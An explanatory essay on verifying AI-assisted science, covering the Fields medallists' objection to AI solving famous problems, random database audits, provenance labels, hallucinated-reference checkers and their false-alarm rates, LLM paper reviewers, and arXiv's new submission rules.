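In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but consider solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because people usually had to develop new ideas to do it, which others then simplified and taught. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers could disrupt this process.

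Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees about the goal but not about the threat. Nguyen points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of understanding, and even of valid proof, have changed before. The original human proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. After the Riemann result, De Toffoli and Duede went further than the medallists, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something people cannot understand should not count as a proof.

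This last argument is partly about the word "proof". Whatever one calls the 17 million lines, they establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and other mathematicians can safely build on it. The medallists' concern remains, because knowing that a theorem is true does not show which of the ideas behind it would work elsewhere. People have begun to look for those ideas. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it is unfinished and still relies on 13 hypotheses it does not prove. A 76,000-line version of the Lean proof appeared five days after the original, and Rubinstein's computers confirmed it too.

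### Why most sciences have no equivalent

King notes that mathematicians establish claims by proof, while empirical scientists rely on physical experiments. A proof checker needs only the axioms, the definitions and the proof. A claim about tumours or proteins also depends on facts about the world, which logic cannot supply. For example, Lean could confirm that a statistical method gives valid results when the checked cases are a random sample, but not that the researchers drew them at random. In the cancer-microbe study, a formal proof that the calculations were correct would not have shown that the DNA came from bacteria.

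Experiments also usually test only some of the cases that a claim covers. If a model predicts 100 randomly chosen proteins correctly, its true error rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20. In a database of 260 million predictions, a 3% error rate would mean nearly eight million errors. A formal proof, by contrast, covers every case in its statement.

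Mathematical results about nature have the same limit. OpenAI's theorem settles what the Navier–Stokes equations imply, but the equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real water is made of molecules. Experiments would have to show whether water ever behaves like the solutions in the proof.

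## Checks on a field's literature and databases

Researchers can check a sample of their field's AI outputs and keep records that let others trace an error once someone finds it, even though nobody is going to measure all 260 million structures in the AlphaFold database or reread every paper that cites a false one.

### Random audits

If a team checks 300 randomly chosen entries in a database and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because the chance of finding no errors at a 1% error rate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of entries checked, almost regardless of the size of the database. The team would need about 3,000 checks without an error to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

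Finding the errors takes much more work than estimating how common they are. If 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors and auditors check a random 5%, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one. If there is only one error, the chance is 5%. Random audits are therefore more likely to reveal widespread errors, such as wrong enzyme labels, than to find one faulty file that many studies use, such as the table of tumour microbes. Checking the most heavily reused files in full makes more sense.

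A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one part of a database. If an enzyme family makes up 1% of a database and half its labels are wrong, but all other labels are correct, the overall error rate is only 0.5%. An audit of 300 entries would have a 22% chance of finding no errors, although a biologist who studies that family would be misled half the time. Auditors can sample each family separately, but checking 300 entries in each of the 37 families that Schnoes and colleagues examined would require 11,100 checks.

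Auditors make mistakes too. If they miss half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 only shows that the error rate is below about 2%. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an LLM with web search audited 75 references that a reference-checking program had classified as hallucinated, and found that eight were real. With a sample this small, the true share of such mistakes could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%, and some of the LLM's verdicts may also be wrong.

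### Provenance labels

Provenance is the record of where a data point came from, including whether it was measured or predicted. Protein databases record it with evidence codes, which show, for example, whether an experiment supports the function assigned to a protein. UniProt also keeps its curated entries in a separate section, Swiss-Prot. Structural biologists keep measured structures in the Protein Data Bank and most predicted ones in the AlphaFold database.

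Goudey and colleagues used evidence codes to look for doubtful enzyme labels. The codes were the only way to pick out the roughly 11,400 proteins whose function experiments had confirmed. The researchers compared these with 10.6 million bacterial proteins in GenBank that had the same labels. About 2 million of the GenBank proteins, or 19%, were less than 35% identical to any confirmed protein with the same label. Some of these labels may be right, since proteins with quite different sequences can have the same function. But curators could check these proteins first, and someone training a model could leave them out.

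Programs that assign labels often calculate a confidence score, but databases rarely store it, according to Goudey and colleagues, so the next program treats a weak guess like a confirmed fact. They also examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found that 73% stated the source of their labels in a structured form. In 10% of those, or 9 million records, the source was an entry that the database had since removed or merged with another. Some of those entries were only duplicates, so not all 9 million labels are suspect. Even trivial corrections spread slowly. The misspelling "Putaitve" was still in 83 GenBank records in 2022, seven years after Promponas and colleagues had reported it.

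Labels can also disappear in a single step. In the civil-war file that Muchlinski and colleagues released, the values their program had filled in looked just like the recorded ones. An extra column would have shown the two teams that reused the file which values were estimated. Provenance is safest when stored with each value, because people often download data without the paper that explains them.

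### Reference checkers

Several programs now check automatically whether cited papers exist. Suppose a journal checks 10,000 references, 30 of which are invented, with a program that flags 90% of invented references and 1% of real ones. Because real references far outnumber invented ones, the program will flag about 100 real references and only 27 invented ones, so about one flag in five will be correct.

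Existing tools do worse than this. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested 13 tools on 1,119 references. Some references were real, and most of the others had planted faults. One tool only looked up each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and the other 12 were LLMs without search. They also tested LLMs that could search databases and a two-stage system of their own. The last column of the table shows what share of each tool's flags would be correct if 2% of references were invented.

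| Tool | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged | Correct flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Two-stage system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Invented references are much rarer than 2% in most fields. Zhao and colleagues estimated the share at 0.27% for PubMed Central, and at that rate only about one in 40 of Gemini's flags would be correct.

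Searching databases did not solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match for it. Every database lacks many real papers, so Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it, and otherwise leaving the decision to a person. Even a careful search misses some real references. Zhao and colleagues could not find 1.54% of theirs after several rounds of matching.

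LLMs without search tend to wrongly flag references to papers published after their training data ended. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on references to papers from 2024 and 2025. A journal that relied on such a model would mostly accuse authors who cite recent work.

The two-stage system, in which a conventional program compares each reference with databases and an LLM checks only the ones that remain uncertain, did best. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper limit. The program alone also does better than the two-stage system if a real paper cited with the wrong conference name doesn't count as hallucinated.

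Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five purpose-built tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
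| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Some of the false alarms arose because the tools misread PDF files, the same fault that misled İlter. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but no tool was accurate enough to use without a human check. Developers do not always measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its tool flagged 94 of 100 known fabrications, but it tested no genuine references, so a tool that flagged every reference would have received a perfect score.

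The machine-learning conference ICLR used an automatic checker on the references in its 2026 submissions but left the final decisions to people. ICLR (2026) acknowledges that the checker had a significant false-positive rate. For example, it flagged references to real papers whose foreign titles had been translated into English. At least three people looked at each flagged submission before the organizers rejected it, and authors could appeal. This procedure is fair but takes a lot of work. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions. If each had 40 references, a checker that wrongly flagged 4% of them would raise about 31,000 false alarms.

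### Retraction alerts

A program can also check whether a cited paper has been retracted. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) presents a free tool that looks up every cited DOI in Retraction Watch's database of about 60,000 entries. The tool then downloads the cited papers where it can and checks their reference lists too. A biologist who cited Hermida and colleagues' study of tumour microbes in early 2025 could have learned from such a check that the study relied on a retracted paper, months before Hermida and colleagues withdrew their own.

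But most papers that cite a retracted source don't depend on it. If every author who cited the *Nature* paper on tumour microbes had received an alert, few of the alerts would have concerned findings that needed to be redone. A useful alert therefore has to reflect why a paper cites the source.

Samsonau's tool tries to do this by sorting citations into eight purposes and weighting each purpose in an experimental reliability score. A citation used as evidence for a claim has a weight of 1.0, one that only gives background has 0.2, and one that gives the source of a tool or dataset has 0.4. The 0.4 seems too low, because the tumour studies depended entirely on their data, whereas a study that cites a false paper to support its argument may still have sound results of its own.

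A search for retractions also misses flawed papers that journals have not yet retracted. Gihawi and colleagues published their criticisms of the *Nature* paper in 2023, but the journal did not retract it until June 2024.

### Checklists, code and raw data

Reporting checklists are meant to prevent errors or expose them before publication. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines drew up REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for ML-based science. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil, describes it as a response to leakage and to other problems that their model info sheets do not cover. One of these other problems is overstatement, such as claiming that a model is ready for hospitals when nobody has tested it outside the study's conditions.

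The post mentions research finding that reporting standards improved the quality of studies in other fields, but it gives no evidence that REFORMS has changed what researchers do. A checklist may not be enough. In a survey that Rao and colleagues cite, 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated references, yet 42% pasted in reference data without checking it. Samsonau reports that four computing conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI and that no author complied. A journal could test a checklist by requiring it for a random half of submissions and comparing the number of errors in the two halves.

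If researchers release their code and raw data, others can check what they did. Luo and colleagues' LLM auditor, for example, did no better than chance until it was given the code and logs as well as the paper. Researchers who use a commercial LLM should also release its outputs, because the model can change, and anyone who reruns it a few months later to reproduce a set of labels might get different ones. Kim and colleagues ran the same test on Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026, and its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 15%.

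### Using LLMs to find errors in papers

Software that reads whole papers could in principle find errors that no database lookup would catch. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a test made up of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported were among the 91. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed, though the researchers considered this very unlikely. Results varied greatly by type of error. In four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

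Newer systems are much better, at least at mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on 29 of the SPOT errors, all in equations or proofs. The tool splits a paper into parts, uses more computation on the harder ones, and searches the web to remove objections that cite nonexistent papers or theorems. It found 90% of the errors, while a single request to the same model found 55%. Neither figure is comparable with o3's 21%, because the 29 errors were of the type o3 found easiest and the grading was more lenient.

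Jayaram and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for this test, but their trial with authors gives some idea of how often the tool is wrong. They offered it to people preparing submissions to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said the tool had found a substantial gap in their theory, and 65% said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. Only 56% of the 124 STOC respondents rated the comments as mostly or entirely factual. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer. Still, authors can dismiss a false objection to their own proof much faster than outside readers can, so using the tool before submission seems sensible.

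Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to see which ones AI reviewers would notice. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, so an editor could catch more errors by combining several of them. This would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

All seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is a serious weakness for ML-based science, because papers often leave out the decisive fact, such as how the researchers filled gaps in a dataset. A checklist may work better here, because it lists the specific information required and makes a missing answer obvious.

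AI reviewing systems differ widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the two best systems caught 61% to 81% of the errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, while two freely available models built to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3%. If a tool finds nothing wrong, an editor who has not tested it on known errors cannot tell whether the paper is sound or the tool misses most errors. Reviewers may also be unable to use the strongest models because, according to Samsonau, major machine-learning conferences forbid them to upload confidential submissions to cloud AI services.

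LLMs can recognize data leakage in at least some papers. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a study that reported about 99% accuracy at recognizing gestures. The study had data from only six people and apparently split it at random, so the same people were in both the training and test sets. All six models identified the problem. But Varga's prompt directed them to the evaluation method and asked whether the results were free of leakage. Varga did not test the models on a sound paper, so the experiment does not show whether they would have raised the same objection to one. The agreement among the six models adds little evidence, because LLMs often make the same mistakes.

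### Who pays for checking

Most of these checks depend on a person to decide whether a warning is right. Ma argues that a field can keep up only while the time needed to check each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the time its members have. The number of papers has risen sharply. Jayaram and colleagues estimate that three leading AI conferences will receive about 74,000 submissions in 2026, compared with 17,000 in 2020. Some reviewers have responded by leaving their reviews to AI. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found that AI had written 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews in full.

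Ma doubts that better AI alone will fix this. People who want easy publications can keep using cheap, unreliable systems, and an improved checker still has to go through every paper. The second reason is weaker, since Google's tool reviewed thousands of papers without difficulty. The limit was how much attention people could give to judging its comments.

Ma proposes that authors do more of the work needed to check their papers. They would supply a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that readers could check one link at a time. For example, if a blueprint takes the author 15 hours to make and cuts each reader's checking time from 10 hours to 6, it saves time overall once four people check the paper. Many papers have fewer careful readers than that. Ma has built a prototype but reports no measurements of how much time it saves.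 An LLM could also produce a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, and readers would then have to check the blueprint too.

The preprint server arXiv has already moved some of the cost to authors. Three of its recent rules are responses to AI:

- Since October 2025, it has accepted survey articles in computer science only after they have passed peer review elsewhere.
- Authors who submit unchecked LLM output risk a one-year suspension.
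- Since 1 October 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration, and rejected papers count towards the limit.

CERN Courier (2026) reports that after the suspension, an author may have to submit papers that have already passed peer review, typically three, before regaining normal access. The suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. This high standard of proof is appropriate when automatic checkers raise so many false alarms. But the rule catches only conspicuous carelessness, and research-integrity experts warned in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that it may be impossible to enforce at scale.

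*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's reasons for its submission limit. The server received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support requests for its staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026), a scientist, objects that the amount of research entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, not on how much research people are doing. That is true, but moderators' time was limited before the rule too, and without a cap a few very productive authors could use up most of it. A stronger objection is that the limit treats careful and careless authors alike.

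arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that detection tools are not hard to find. The difficulty is the work of testing them and putting them into use, because they soon stop being useful as AI improves and authors adapt to them.
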